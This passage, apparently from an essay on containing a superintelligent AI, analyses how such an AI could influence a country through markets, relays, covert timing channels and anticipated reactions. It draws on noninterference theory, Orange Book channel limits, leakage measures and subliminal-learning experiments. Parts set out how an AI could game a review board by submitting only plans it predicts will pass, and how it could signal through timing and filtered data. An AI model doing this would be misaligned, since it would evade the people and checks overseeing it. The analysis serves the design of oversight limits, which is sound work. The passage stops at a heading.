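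Capping how much the AI can buy would limit its effect on prices while keeping some of the gains. A cap of 1% of the world's copper would allow a price rise of about 2%. But a 1% cap would allow a rise of nearly 8% in a market where the elasticity of supply was 0.03, as in the rough estimate for memory, and the elasticity of demand was −0.1, a typical short-run figure for electricity. In financial markets, the square-root law makes volume caps less effective than they seem, since cutting an order by 90% reduces its price impact by only about 68%. A cap on the price effect would be more precise, but it would require knowing what the price would have been without the AI. The AI could also send signals by choosing when to buy within its limit.

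With a fixed-price window, the AI would buy a set amount each month from a human agency at a price agreed years ahead. If it had to take the full amount, its monthly orders would reveal nothing, as with Lampson's masking. But the agency would still have to get the copper from somewhere, so other buyers would pay more. Long-term contracts can also make the rest of the market less stable. AI companies and cloud providers are signing three-to-five-year contracts for memory, according to *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026). If such contracts cover 70% of output, extra demand equal to 3% of output is 10% of what is left for other buyers.

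The AI could also add to the supply. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to bring their own new power stations. In the Texas model, allowing new gas plants beside the data centres cut the increase in household costs by less than half, from 1.64 to 0.92 cents.

Compensation would leave the price change in place and repay the people who lose from it. In the copper example, the mine owners' gains would more than cover the other buyers' losses. But calculating each person's loss would again require estimating the price without the AI, and payments from the AI would give it a new way to influence the country. It is also unclear who should pay for an effect that involves no trade. The medicine company, for example, lost $41 a dose because of a competitor that never sold any, while its patients gained the same amount.

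## Influence relayed through third parties

Through a relay, the AI can influence people who have never dealt with it. A relay is a third party, such as a market, company, government or person, that deals with both the AI and those people. The shipping company that changed its routes to serve the plateau is a relay, because the change delayed the country's imports.

Suppose A may affect B and B may affect C, but A must not affect C. The original purge test requires that deleting A's actions leave C's view unchanged, even when A's influence passes through B. Rushby found that such a rule makes sense only if B consists of two parts that never communicate. The shipping company would need one office to take the AI's bookings and another to run the ships that serve the country, and neither could know the other's timetable.

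Engineers often want a less drastic rule than a complete ban on influence. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Everything on the network side originates on the private side, so a complete ban would leave nothing to send. The designers want the body of each message to go through an encryption unit and the address, which the network must read, to go through a separate bypass. This kind of rule is called intransitive noninterference, because A may affect B and B may affect C without A being allowed to affect C directly.

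### Purging along permitted chains

In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer tried to cover relayed influence, but their method was wrong. Haigh and Young published the first satisfactory definition a few years later, and Rushby made it precise. This definition's modified purge keeps an action if a chain of later, permitted actions could have carried its effects to the observer.

Suppose a treaty sets up a review board as a gateway, meaning a relay through which influence may pass, usually after review. The AI may affect the board and the board may affect a town, but the AI may not affect the town directly. To find out which actions the town may learn about, start a list with only the town on it and work through the history from the last action to the first:

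1. If whoever took the action may directly affect anyone on the list, keep the action and add that party to the list.
2. Otherwise, delete the action.

Say the AI submits a plan for a flood wall, the board forwards whatever is on its desk to the town, and the AI then submits a plan for a bridge. Working backwards, we reach the bridge first. Only the town is on the list, and the AI may not affect the town, so we delete the bridge. The board may affect the town, so we keep the forwarding and add the board to the list. The AI may affect the board, so we keep the wall as well. In symbols,

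ipurge(wall, forward, bridge) = wall, forward

The system is secure if

view(w, u) = view(ipurge(w, u), u)

for every history w and every party u. The town may therefore learn about the wall but not the bridge. The original purge would have left only "forward". The board would then have forwarded an empty desk, the town would have noticed, and the system would have failed because the board did its job. If the AI posted the bridge plan directly on the town's website, the system would fail the modified test too.

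Rushby also had to change the method of proof. Forwarding breaks step consistency, because two states can look alike to the town while different plans are on the board's desk. Rushby's weaker condition applies only when the two states also look alike to whoever is acting. What the town sees next can then depend only on what the town and the board could already see.

### What one decision lets through

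Roscoe and Goldsmith objected in 1999 that this definition is too weak. If the AI submits 50 confidential plans and the board then posts its opening hours, the modified purge keeps all 50 submissions because the board has acted. A system that showed the town every plan at that moment would satisfy the definition, although the board never meant to release any of them.

They proposed a stricter definition based on determinism, in which the actions of the town and the board alone determine what the town sees. Van der Meyden (2007) showed in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* that one version of their proposal is the same as the original purge test. That test can work for a gateway if the board has a separate command for everything it might say. For example, a clerk could type out each approved plan instead of forwarding the file. Deleting the AI's submission from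 the history would leave the clerk's typing in place, so the town would still see the same text.

This prevents accidental releases, but it hides the influence. Without the submission, the clerk would have had nothing to type. The system passes only because the model represents the clerk's typing as an outside command and leaves out the reason for it.

### Relays that pass on what they never learned

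Van der Meyden found a different weakness in Haigh and Young's definition. Suppose two AIs claim the same copper deposit, each by filing with its own review board, and each board then reports to the town. The modified purge keeps all four actions in their original order, so the town may learn which AI filed first. But the boards are the town's only sources, and they couldn't work out the order even together, because each saw only one claim and they have no shared clock.

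To rule this out, van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, sets out a definition called TA-security. Imagine that every party keeps a file of the most it could legitimately know, and that all the files start empty. When somebody acts, each party they may affect updates its file:

new file = (old file, the actor's file, the action)

All other files stay the same. The system is secure if any two histories that give the town the same file also give it the same view. In the copper example, the town's file contains one claim copied from each board and is identical whichever AI filed first, so the town's view must be identical too.

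TA-security still allows a board to forward a sealed envelope, because the files record what each party could have known. Van der Meyden gives the example of a person who forwards an email attachment without opening it. His stricter definition, TO-security, replaces the actor's file with a record of what the actor has actually done and observed, so the board can pass on only what it has seen.

From strictest to loosest, the four definitions are the original purge test, TO-security, TA-security, and Haigh and Young's definition. A system that meets one also meets those after it, but may fail those before it. *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues, 2011) gives efficient algorithms for checking any finite system against every definition except TO-security. It proves that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case for TO-security, the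 definition that comes closest to making the board read what it forwards.

Treaties also change, and the town might replace its board. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) points out that earlier definitions for rules that change were built on the modified purge, so they give the wrong answer in cases like the copper claims.

### Trusting the gateway

These definitions control the route that influence takes and assume that whatever the gateway releases is acceptable. Rushby describes the component that releases secrets as "presumably trusted" and treats what such components must do as a separate problem. This is reasonable for an encryption device, whose trusted parts, as Eggert and colleagues explain, are meant to be simple enough for engineers to verify.

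Nobody can verify a review board like that, and a superintelligence might understand its members better than they understand themselves. Suppose the board approves one plan in five, and the AI can predict its decision correctly 90% of the time, whether the answer will be yes or no. The AI drafts many plans and submits only those it expects the board to approve. The share that succeeds is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

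With one submission a month, the board would approve about eight plans a year instead of two or three, without changing its standards and without the AI having to lie.

Even a board that never made a mistake would leave the AI a lot of choice. If 1,000 plans would meet the board's standards, the AI's choice among them can carry up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. The AI could pick the plan that best served its own purposes, and the result would count as authorised under every definition above.

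Lobbyists and lawyers also study the people they need to persuade, and most societies tolerate this. But their opponents can usually study the same people and argue the other side. No one in the town would be able to predict the board as well as the AI.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Some gateways check every message and still let through influence they can't detect. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which one AI model learns from another's output. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that included anything other than numbers and trained a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls over 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect generally disappeared if the two models were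 built from different base models.

Subliminal learning can be fragile even between copies of the same model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with publicly available models, using 10,000 lists of numbers for each training run. The trait passed on when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they retrained the whole model. The effect also depended on whether the question came with the same standard instruction as the training data. In one set of runs, the share of answers that named wolves rose from 9% to 50% with the instruction, but only to 13% without it. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. They couldn't test their explanation on OpenAI's models, where Cloud's team had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish the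 details of its training service.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences and some habits of wording also passed between models that handle images, through an unrelated task involving pictures and numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found that the second model often picked up a related preference instead of the original. An inspector who tested only for the original preference could therefore miss the transfer.

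A bias hidden in a dataset is easier to identify when the inspector knows which model produced the data. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied data from which every explicit reference to a bias had been removed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.83 at identifying the bias's topic when they knew the source model and 0.46 when they didn't.

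These results are a problem for TO-security, which requires a relay to have observed the data it passes on but not to have understood it. The filter in Cloud's experiment met this requirement because it examined every character, yet it could not detect a fondness for owls in a list of numbers.

Software is a more realistic route for this influence than lists of numbers read by people. The experiments aren't evidence that such lists could change people's preferences, since people aren't copies of the model that wrote them. A company in a third country, however, might train a translation program on text from the plateau and sell it to the country's schools. The results so far suggest that little influence would pass this way if the program and the AI had no common origin, but the company might not know whether they had one.

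### Words that spread from AI to people

People can also relay an AI's influence without knowing it. ChatGPT's early versions used certain words, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", much more often than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for these words in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended the study to April 2026. They used only unscripted conversations, from 824,634 episodes, so that speakers couldn't be reading out text a chatbot had written.

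To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers combined data on other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared about 44% more often than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a plausible range of 22% to 63%. It rose by about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result could be chance, and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis using various earlier months as the release date, they found no such rise.

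An experiment with 496 people tested the cause more directly. Each participant played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

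Use of "delve" later fell. By the end of the study, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also used it less. People who avoid a word because an AI uses it often are also influenced by the AI, so a comparison with a world without ChatGPT would include both the rise and the fall.

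Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found similar results in a smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change*. They compared 22.1 million words of conversation from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly, while synonyms showed no clear trend. Two others, "crucial" and "realm", became significantly less common. They leave open whether AI caused the changes or the language was already changing in that direction.

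*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found a similar pattern in news writing. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, words associated with AI became 15.1% more common on average, while comparable words became 4.5% less common. This is weaker evidence of relaying, because chatbots may have written some of the articles.

None of these studies traced a word from a chatbot to one person and then to another. A podcast host who says "delve" may have picked it up from ChatGPT, a colleague or a newspaper. Yakura and colleagues simulated the later steps and found that one well-connected source could change the speech of people who had no direct contact with it. Their result makes a longer chain plausible, but nobody has measured one. The country might therefore adopt some of the AI's vocabulary from foreign visitors and broadcasts without ever receiving a message from the plateau.

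### Responsibility for what a relay does

International courts have long had to decide when a state is responsible for what others do with its help. The best-known case is the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, usually called Nicaragua v. United States. It concerned the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government with American support.

The Court accepted that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the contras. But it did not attribute their violations of the laws of war to the United States, because that required "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred, and the Court found insufficient proof of such control. It did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, including supporting the contras and mining Nicaraguan waters.

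*Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law* criticises the Court for not holding the United States fully responsible after finding that it had done much to create the force. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also rejected the test as too demanding for organised armed groups. It ruled that "overall control" of a group was enough, even if the state hadn't directed each operation. The International Court of Justice kept its own test in its 2007 ruling on the Srebrenica genocide.

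The 1986 judgment also dealt with a state that may have relayed weapons without knowing it. The Court found that weapons had crossed Nicaragua on their way to rebels in El Salvador until early 1981, but it didn't hold Nicaragua's government responsible, because a state's control of its territory doesn't prove that it knows about everything that happens there. The Court added that Nicaragua couldn't reasonably be expected to stop traffic that the United States had failed to stop even with all its surveillance equipment. This reasoning would give much less protection to an AI that could watch every road and port from orbit.

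Neither control test would cover most of the AI's influence through relays. The shipping company changes its routes to make money, and the AI doesn't direct or control it. The AI would not be responsible under either test for the country's late imports, even if it had predicted the delay to the hour and placed its bookings to cause it.

A rule based on foresight would cover that case by making the AI responsible for whatever it could predict a relay would do. But the better the AI was at predicting, the more it would be responsible for, until the rule was almost as strict as noninterference. A rule based on intent would be narrower, but people would have to find out why the AI had made its bookings.

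The Court's treatment of American support suggests a more practical approach. A treaty could list the dealings with relays that the AI must avoid, such as arming a group, paying a political party or buying a newspaper that people in the country read. The AI would break the treaty by doing any of these, and nobody would have to prove that it controlled what the relay did next.

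## Limits on information flow as a standard of tolerance

A treaty can forbid the AI to arm a group or buy a newspaper, but it can't prevent every slowdown on the cable or change in the river's temperature. The country could set a tolerance cap, a stated upper limit on the influence people will accept because they can't remove it. The US Defense Department set limits of this kind on covert channels in its own computers in the 1980s, when most experts believed such channels were inevitable.

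### The Orange Book thresholds

The limits appear in the Orange Book's *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. "Orange Book" is the nickname of the department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, which it published in 1983 and made a standard in 1985. The guideline sorts channels by how fast they can leak:

| Bits per second | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | Ignore |
| 0.1 to 1 | Usually acceptable, but the system should be able to record their use |
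| 1 to 100 | Remove, or slow to 1 or less, where practical |
| Over 100 | "High", and out of place in a secure system |

The figure of 100 came from computer terminals, many of which ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as ordinary equipment displayed it. The figure of 1 was a compromise over cost, because many slow channels were built so deeply into a system's design that closing them would be expensive. Recording a channel's use cost much less and gave administrators a chance to notice a serious leak and deal with it.

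Terminals were a poor basis for a security limit. Home internet connections now commonly carry 100 million bits per second, so the same comparison would set the threshold a million times higher, even though secrets are no less sensitive. The rules also had a large gap because, as Proctor and Neumann point out, they restricted timing channels only in the two most secure classes of system.

Gligor warns that records of a channel's use generally can't show what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. An auditor also can't tell a message from noise unless the record is an unbroken string of zeros or ones. Similarly, a log of the plateau's power use would show that it varied, but not whether the AI was signalling or just doing other work.

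In his 1993 guide, Gligor conceded that the values of 0.1 and 1 were "not justified based on any specific policy". He argued that the right limit depends on what a system is used for.

In the first example, a computer holds 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2.1 million bits. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, 100 times the Orange Book's "high" rate, leaks one image in about 200 seconds, or up to 18 an hour. This is less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considered the threat negligible because a spy would have to use the channel for so long that an audit would very probably reveal it.

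In the second, the computer generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which stays in use for about 8 hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a whole key in

64 / 0.1 = 640 seconds

or just under 11 minutes, which leaves a spy more than 7 hours to use it. Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which the key would take almost 9 hours to leak. The tolerable rates in the two examples differ by a factor of five million.

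Even these limits are too high if some bits matter more than others. A spy who needs only one specific photograph can get it in three and a half minutes. At 0.002 bits per second, half of a 64-bit key leaks in about four and a half hours. An ordinary computer could then try the remaining 2³² (4.3 billion) possible keys within minutes.

### Short messages and slow leaks

Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be zero for a channel that works perfectly well for a while. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel that takes 1 tick of the clock to send the first bit, 2 ticks to send the second, 4 to send the third, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

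n / (2ⁿ − 1)

which approaches zero as *n* grows. But the first 4 bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is an hour, the AI could tell an accomplice which of 16 ministers to approach before the day was over. Another of their channels delivers 100 bits in the first tick and nothing but noise afterwards, and its capacity is also zero.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It specifies how long a message may be, how quickly it may arrive and how accurate it may be. For example, a rule might forbid any channel that can deliver 10 bits within a week with more than 60% accuracy. The limits could be tighter for more sensitive information.

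Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, make a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise and those that only a sustained, fast leak would compromise. Gligor's encryption keys are in the first group and his satellite images are in the second. Carrara and Adams argue that capacity is an especially poor measure of risk for the first group.

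Proctor and Neumann objected to rate limits more generally, arguing that a slow channel delays a leak without preventing it. A channel so noisy that only a millionth of a bit per second gets through can still deliver the answer to a yes-or-no question in about 12 days. Suppose another channel sends one bit every 17 minutes, and a quarter of the bits are wrong. If the sender keeps repeating the answer, the receiver can be 99% sure of it in about five hours.

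Slow leaks have been accepted in some special cases, such as when the information would be out of date before it arrived, or when exploiting the channel would cost more than the secret was worth. An AI's network traffic on a given night might be an example of the first, since few people will care about it a year later. But delay is a weak defence against an AI that expects to exist for centuries and can start sending a message decades before it needs the reply.

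### Enforcing a cap

Lampson's masking can reduce a signal to zero by having the AI keep its visible behaviour to a schedule fixed in advance. This is wasteful, because the AI has to run its furnaces even on nights when it doesn't need them.

Adding noise sometimes reduces performance much less. Gligor gives the example of an operating system that numbers programs in the order they start. One program can signal to another by either starting a third program or not, and the receiver checks for a gap in the numbers. This channel can carry 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems, but assigning the numbers at random can make that rate negligible with almost no effect on performance. Another method, called fuzzy time, lets programs see only a randomly distorted clock, and it slowed one computer by just 5% to 6%. Fuzzy time depends on the operating system controlling every clock that a program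 can read, and nobody has that control over the clocks in a country.

Noise is also unreliable. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* notes that noise controls timing channels only for particular kinds of work, and that researchers have built channels that work despite it.

Fixed release times remove an AI's choice of when to send something. Suppose the AI posts one flood forecast a day on a public website. If it can post at any second, its choice of time can carry log₂ 86,400 bits (about 16.4). If it can post only on the hour, that falls to log₂ 24 bits (about 4.6). If it has to post at noon, the time carries no information, although the AI could still signal by skipping a day or by changing the forecast's wording.

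The pump, the buffer that blurs the timing of acknowledgements, is more flexible because the engineers who run it can adjust its random delays to meet a chosen limit on capacity. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed and built it, and *The Pump*, by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, traces more than ten years of its development there. According to Moskowitz and Kang, the pump also makes even a very short message hard to send quickly, so it helps to satisfy the small message criterion too. The country could use a pump to pass its satellite warnings to the AI.

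*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a way to keep the total leakage through timing below any chosen bound, though it makes the system somewhat slower. A device predicts when each output will be ready and releases it only at the predicted time. If an output isn't ready by then, the device switches to a slower schedule, and the switch leaks some information.

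A simple version doubles the interval after every miss. Suppose a hospital always has scans waiting, and the device releases one of the AI's results every 4 seconds. After the first miss it releases one every 8 seconds, then every 16, and so on. As long as the AI keeps to the schedule, the hospital learns nothing from the timing, so all the information is in when the misses happen. *N* misses take at least

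4 × (2ᴺ − 1) seconds

so a century has room for only 29. Each could fall at any of about 790 million scheduled times, which amounts to 29.6 bits. The total is therefore at most 29 × 29.6, or about 860 bits in a hundred years.

The bound limits the leak to a few hundred bits at most, even if the AI misses deadlines on purpose. But after 10 misses, each result would take over an hour, and hospital patients could die because of the delay. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) adds that practical workloads are hard to predict, and that the method causes needless delays when most variation in timing is harmless.

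*Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) considers a program whose running time depends on a secret, and adds delays so that several of its running times look the same. The delays should leave an observer as uncertain as possible without slowing the program by more than a set amount. Finding the best fixed set of delays is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### How leakage adds up

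The Orange Book's limits apply to each channel separately. A thousand channels of 0.09 bits per second would each be slow enough to ignore, but together they could carry 90 bits per second. The country would share far more than a thousand things with the AI, which might serve as channels. Gligor recommended taking combinations of channels into account, but the criteria didn't require it.

Leakage also adds up over time, though not always at the same pace. Suppose the AI controls a lamp on the border and can turn it on or off every night. Over a century, or 36,525 nights, it can send 36,525 bits. If it can turn the lamp off only once and never back on, there are 36,526 possible histories, which is about 15 bits. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* proves that in every deterministic system with a finite number of states, total leakage grows either linearly with time, like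 the first lamp's, or logarithmically, like the second's. An efficient algorithm can determine which. The paper describes logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous. That makes sense for secrets, but a choice that the AI can make only once, such as flooding a valley, could affect people more than a century of nightly lamp signals.

Differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual, has a well-developed way of budgeting for leaks. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies use it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. It adds random noise so that, for any result or set of results,

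P(result with a person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without them)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. This is like the purge test with some slack, since it compares what an observer sees with and without one party's contribution. If ε is 0, the probabilities have to be identical. A larger ε allows a larger difference.

Suppose the country applied this to the AI and set ε at 0.01 per day. The AI's actions on any one day could then raise the probability of any event in the country by at most about 1%, in relative terms. But the daily budgets add up. Over a year the total is 3.65, which allows the probability to rise by a factor of e^3.65, or about 38. An event that had a 1% chance without the AI's actions could have a 38% chance with them. Over a century the total is 365, which gives no protection. More careful accounting makes the total grow more slowly, in exchange for a small chance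 that the guarantee fails.

A statistics office can set a total budget and stop publishing when it runs out, but the AI would have to shut down to stop warming the river. To keep the total over a century at 1, the country would have to limit ε to about 0.00003 per day. For an event with an even chance of happening, people would need more than a billion observations to detect a change that small, so they could hardly tell whether the AI was within its limit.

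### What a few bits can do

The Orange Book treats a covert channel of 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Over a century, such a channel could carry about 3.2 billion bits, or 394 megabytes. That is enough for roughly 65 million words of plain English text, or several hundred books.

Much less would be enough to do harm. Because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits can identify any living person to somebody who has a numbered list of everyone. Sending 33 bits takes 33 seconds at 1 bit per second. Even the slow cable from the plateau, at one bit every 138 nights, could send them in about twelve and a half years. Identifying one of the country's ten million people takes only 24 bits.

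If everything else stays the same, a cap of *n* bits guarantees that the AI can choose among at most 2ⁿ different histories for the country. But the cap doesn't limit how different those histories are, so with one bit the AI might be choosing between peace and war.

How much a bit matters depends partly on the decision it affects. Turning on the lamp on the border changes nothing if nobody pays attention to it, but the same bit could raise interest rates for ten million people if the central bank treats the lamp as a forecast of the AI's copper orders.

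The AI's influence also depends on how well it can predict the results. Suppose it has 10 bits, and so can choose among 1,024 histories whose value to it follows a bell curve. With perfect predictions, it can pick the best history, which will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real values, it gains about 1.6 standard deviations, and if they are worthless, it gains nothing on average. Better forecasting could therefore double the AI's influence without any extra bits, just as forecasting made it possible to steer a hurricane with the cooling vent.

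### Weighting leakage by consequence

Some measures of leakage take more account of what the receiver can do with it. Min-entropy leakage compares the chance of guessing a secret in one try before and after the leak:

L = log₂ (chance after / chance before)

*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* gives the example of a system that reveals a whole secret one time in eight and otherwise reveals nothing. If the secret is a random 64-bit key, the chance of guessing it rises from 1 in 2⁶⁴ to about 1 in 8, a min-entropy leakage of 61 bits. The mutual information is only 8 bits, so by that measure the system looks fairly secure.

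A broader measure, g-leakage, replaces the chance of a correct guess with the receiver's expected gain. A gain function, g(w, x), specifies how much the receiver gains from action *w* if the secret is *x*. It could give partial credit for a close guess or for guessing part of the secret.

*Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that shows why the gain function alone isn't enough. A system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals one of them. For a spy who needs the whole list, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. For a spy who needs just one password, it rises from about 1 in 1,000 to certainty. Both chances increase by a factor of 1,024, so the g-leakage is 10 bits in each case. Alvim and colleagues suggest also measuring the difference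 between the chances before and after the leak, which is practically zero for the first spy and 0.999 for the second. If the gains are in money, the difference is the leak's monetary value to the spy.

Differences can also be misleading. Alvim and colleagues note that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more significant than a rise from 0.4 to 0.7, though both are increases of 0.3.

A channel's g-leakage can't exceed its min-capacity, the highest min-entropy leakage it can produce, whatever the receiver already believes and whatever the gain function. A lamp that is either on or off has a min-capacity of 1 bit, so seeing it can at most double anyone's expected gain. The country could therefore set a cap without knowing what decisions people might base on the lamp. Similar limits apply to secrets that are only indirectly connected to the channel. If the AI's power use happens to reveal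 that a flood is coming, the channel's min-capacity still limits what people can learn about the flood by watching the power use.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because doubling a gain of $1 billion adds another $1 billion. It also assumes that gains are never negative. If a trader has equal chances of winning or losing $1 million, the expected gain is zero. The trader could use one bit to be sure of winning, which would raise the expected gain to $1 million, more than any multiple of zero.

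More seriously, these measures assume a receiver who interprets the leak correctly and makes the best use of it. On that assumption, information can't make the receiver worse off on average. But people in the country might mistake a flare on the plateau for an explosion and die in a crush as they flee. The g-leakage would count only what a well-informed observer could gain from the flare. To count the deaths, the country would need to measure how much worse off the flare leaves people, given how they actually respond. That would require a forecast of their behaviour, and the AI might well be the best forecaster.

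Computing any of these measures for a whole country is infeasible. Alvim and colleagues found fast methods for some versions, but another is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method for it that is always fast. Even the fast methods start from a table with a row for everything the sender might do and a column for everything the receiver might see. With 33 bits on each side, the table would have about 7 × 10¹⁹ entries, and somebody would have to estimate the probability in each one. The calculation is realistic for something narrow, such as a dam whose operators watch one gauge and decide whether to open the gates.

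### What a usable cap would specify

A single figure in bits per second would leave out most of what matters. A usable cap would have to specify at least:

1. The total for all channels together, over a stated period, so that many small leaks can't add up to a large one.
2. The longest message that may get through in an hour or a week, and how accurate it may be.
3. The decisions that need a stricter limit, such as elections and evacuations.
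4. What the receivers already know, since a flicker that means nothing to most people could be clear to an accomplice with a codebook.
5. How well the AI can forecast the results of its actions, with a review whenever its forecasts improve.
6. Who measures the leakage, who runs the buffers and what happens if the AI exceeds the limit.

For example, a treaty might allow 1,000 bits per century through the hospital service and the cable together, with no more than 4 bits in any week and none in the week before an election. People could enforce that if they ran the equipment that held back the AI's results and traffic, and if the AI had no way around it. They couldn't limit information flow through the weather this way, because there is nowhere to put a buffer between a cooling vent and the storms it might influence.

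A cap on signals can't limit a presence effect, even if the cap is zero. In the earlier example of the mathematics students, the channel's capacity was already zero, but the AI's existence still put some of them off the subject.

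## Influence through anticipation of what the AI could do

The AI influenced parliament's decision to shelve its mining bill only through what members thought it could do. It had not objected to the mine or threatened anyone. Similarly, the medicine company cut its price to keep out a competitor that never came.

In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of influence the rule of anticipated reactions. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, had said in private that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought this badly understated the public's influence, because officials considered almost every day how Parliament and the public would react to a possible move. The better they guessed, the less often they had to reverse course, and the less visible the public's influence was.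 Friedrich therefore treated even one forced reversal as a sign that public opinion had probably shaped many other decisions.

### Who has power when nobody acts

Baldwin writes in *Power and International Relations* that the most widely accepted idea of power is Robert Dahl's, in which A causes, or can cause, B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In 1957 Dahl also required A's action to come before B's response. Herbert Simon had pointed out in 1953 that any test based on who acted first fails when B anticipates A, because B responds before A acts, and A may never act at all. A log of the mining case would show a parliament changing its mind and an AI doing nothing. If the AI later began digging for the same ore elsewhere, the order of events would even suggest that parliament had influenced the AI.

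Jack Nagel's 1975 definition of power avoids this problem by leaving actions out. For Nagel, power is an actual or potential causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. To apply it here, we would change what the AI wants, hold everything else fixed and see whether parliament decides differently.

On Nagel's definition, whether the AI has power over the mine depends on how well people know what it wants. Suppose its builders published its goals, which include keeping the ore in the ground, and members shelved the bill after reading them. If the AI had wanted something else, members would have read that and passed the bill, so it has power over the mine even if it never acts. But suppose the members only guessed that the AI would object, and it doesn't care about the ore. They would have shelved the bill whatever it wanted, so it has no power over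 the mine, although the mine would be open if nobody had built the AI. Friedrich's rule covers both cases because members acted on a reaction they expected, while the test of who moved first misses both.

People who have no idea what the AI wants may decide that it is safest to do nothing and drop every large project the AI might notice. By keeping its wishes secret, an AI could disrupt the country more while having less power in Nagel's sense.

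Other definitions require intention. Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor can carry out its own will despite resistance, and *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* describes an account in which A has power over B only if A can intentionally get B to think and act as A intends. An AI could have power in either sense without having used it on the mining bill. Baldwin argues that a causal definition can include unintended effects, which may help or harm the people affected. When the United States deterred a Soviet nuclear attack on North America, mainly for its own security, it also protected Canada. Fear of the AI might likewise stop another state from invading the country next door.

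*Power and luck* (2012) discusses Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying adds to that probability. If we invent some figures, the mining bill might have a 30% chance of failing in a world without the AI, 80% with the AI nearby but silent, and 95% if the AI lobbied against it. If the AI wants the bill to fail, its luck is 80% and its decisiveness is 15 percentage points, but 50 points of that luck exist only because people fear the AI. Barry measured power by how much opposition an actor can overcome, so he could still call the AI very powerful, but its largest effect on this bill would count as luck.

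Nagel explained anticipated reactions with subjective expected utility, as Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, describe. People weight each possible outcome by how likely they think it is. If the mine is worth $2 billion, and members think the AI would retaliate with probability *p* and do damage worth *L*, they shelve the bill when

*p* × *L* > $2 billion

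Suppose deferring to an AI would cost people $2 billion, and they defer only if they expect to lose more than that to retaliation. If the AI could do $20 billion of damage, they defer when they think retaliation is more than 10% likely. If it could do $2 trillion, anything above 0.1% is enough. So the more capable the AI is, the more completely people have to believe its promise not to retaliate before the promise changes what they do.

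People can form such beliefs without any experience of the AI. Samuel and Zelditch list reports from third parties, experience of similar actors, and tradition as other sources. They also expected that as a power relation settles, the stronger party gets more compliance from the same resources while making fewer demands and threats. They offered this as an intuition that a theory should explain, and did not measure it. If they are right, decades without a threat from the plateau would be poor evidence that people there had stopped accommodating it.

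### Sparrows that heard predators

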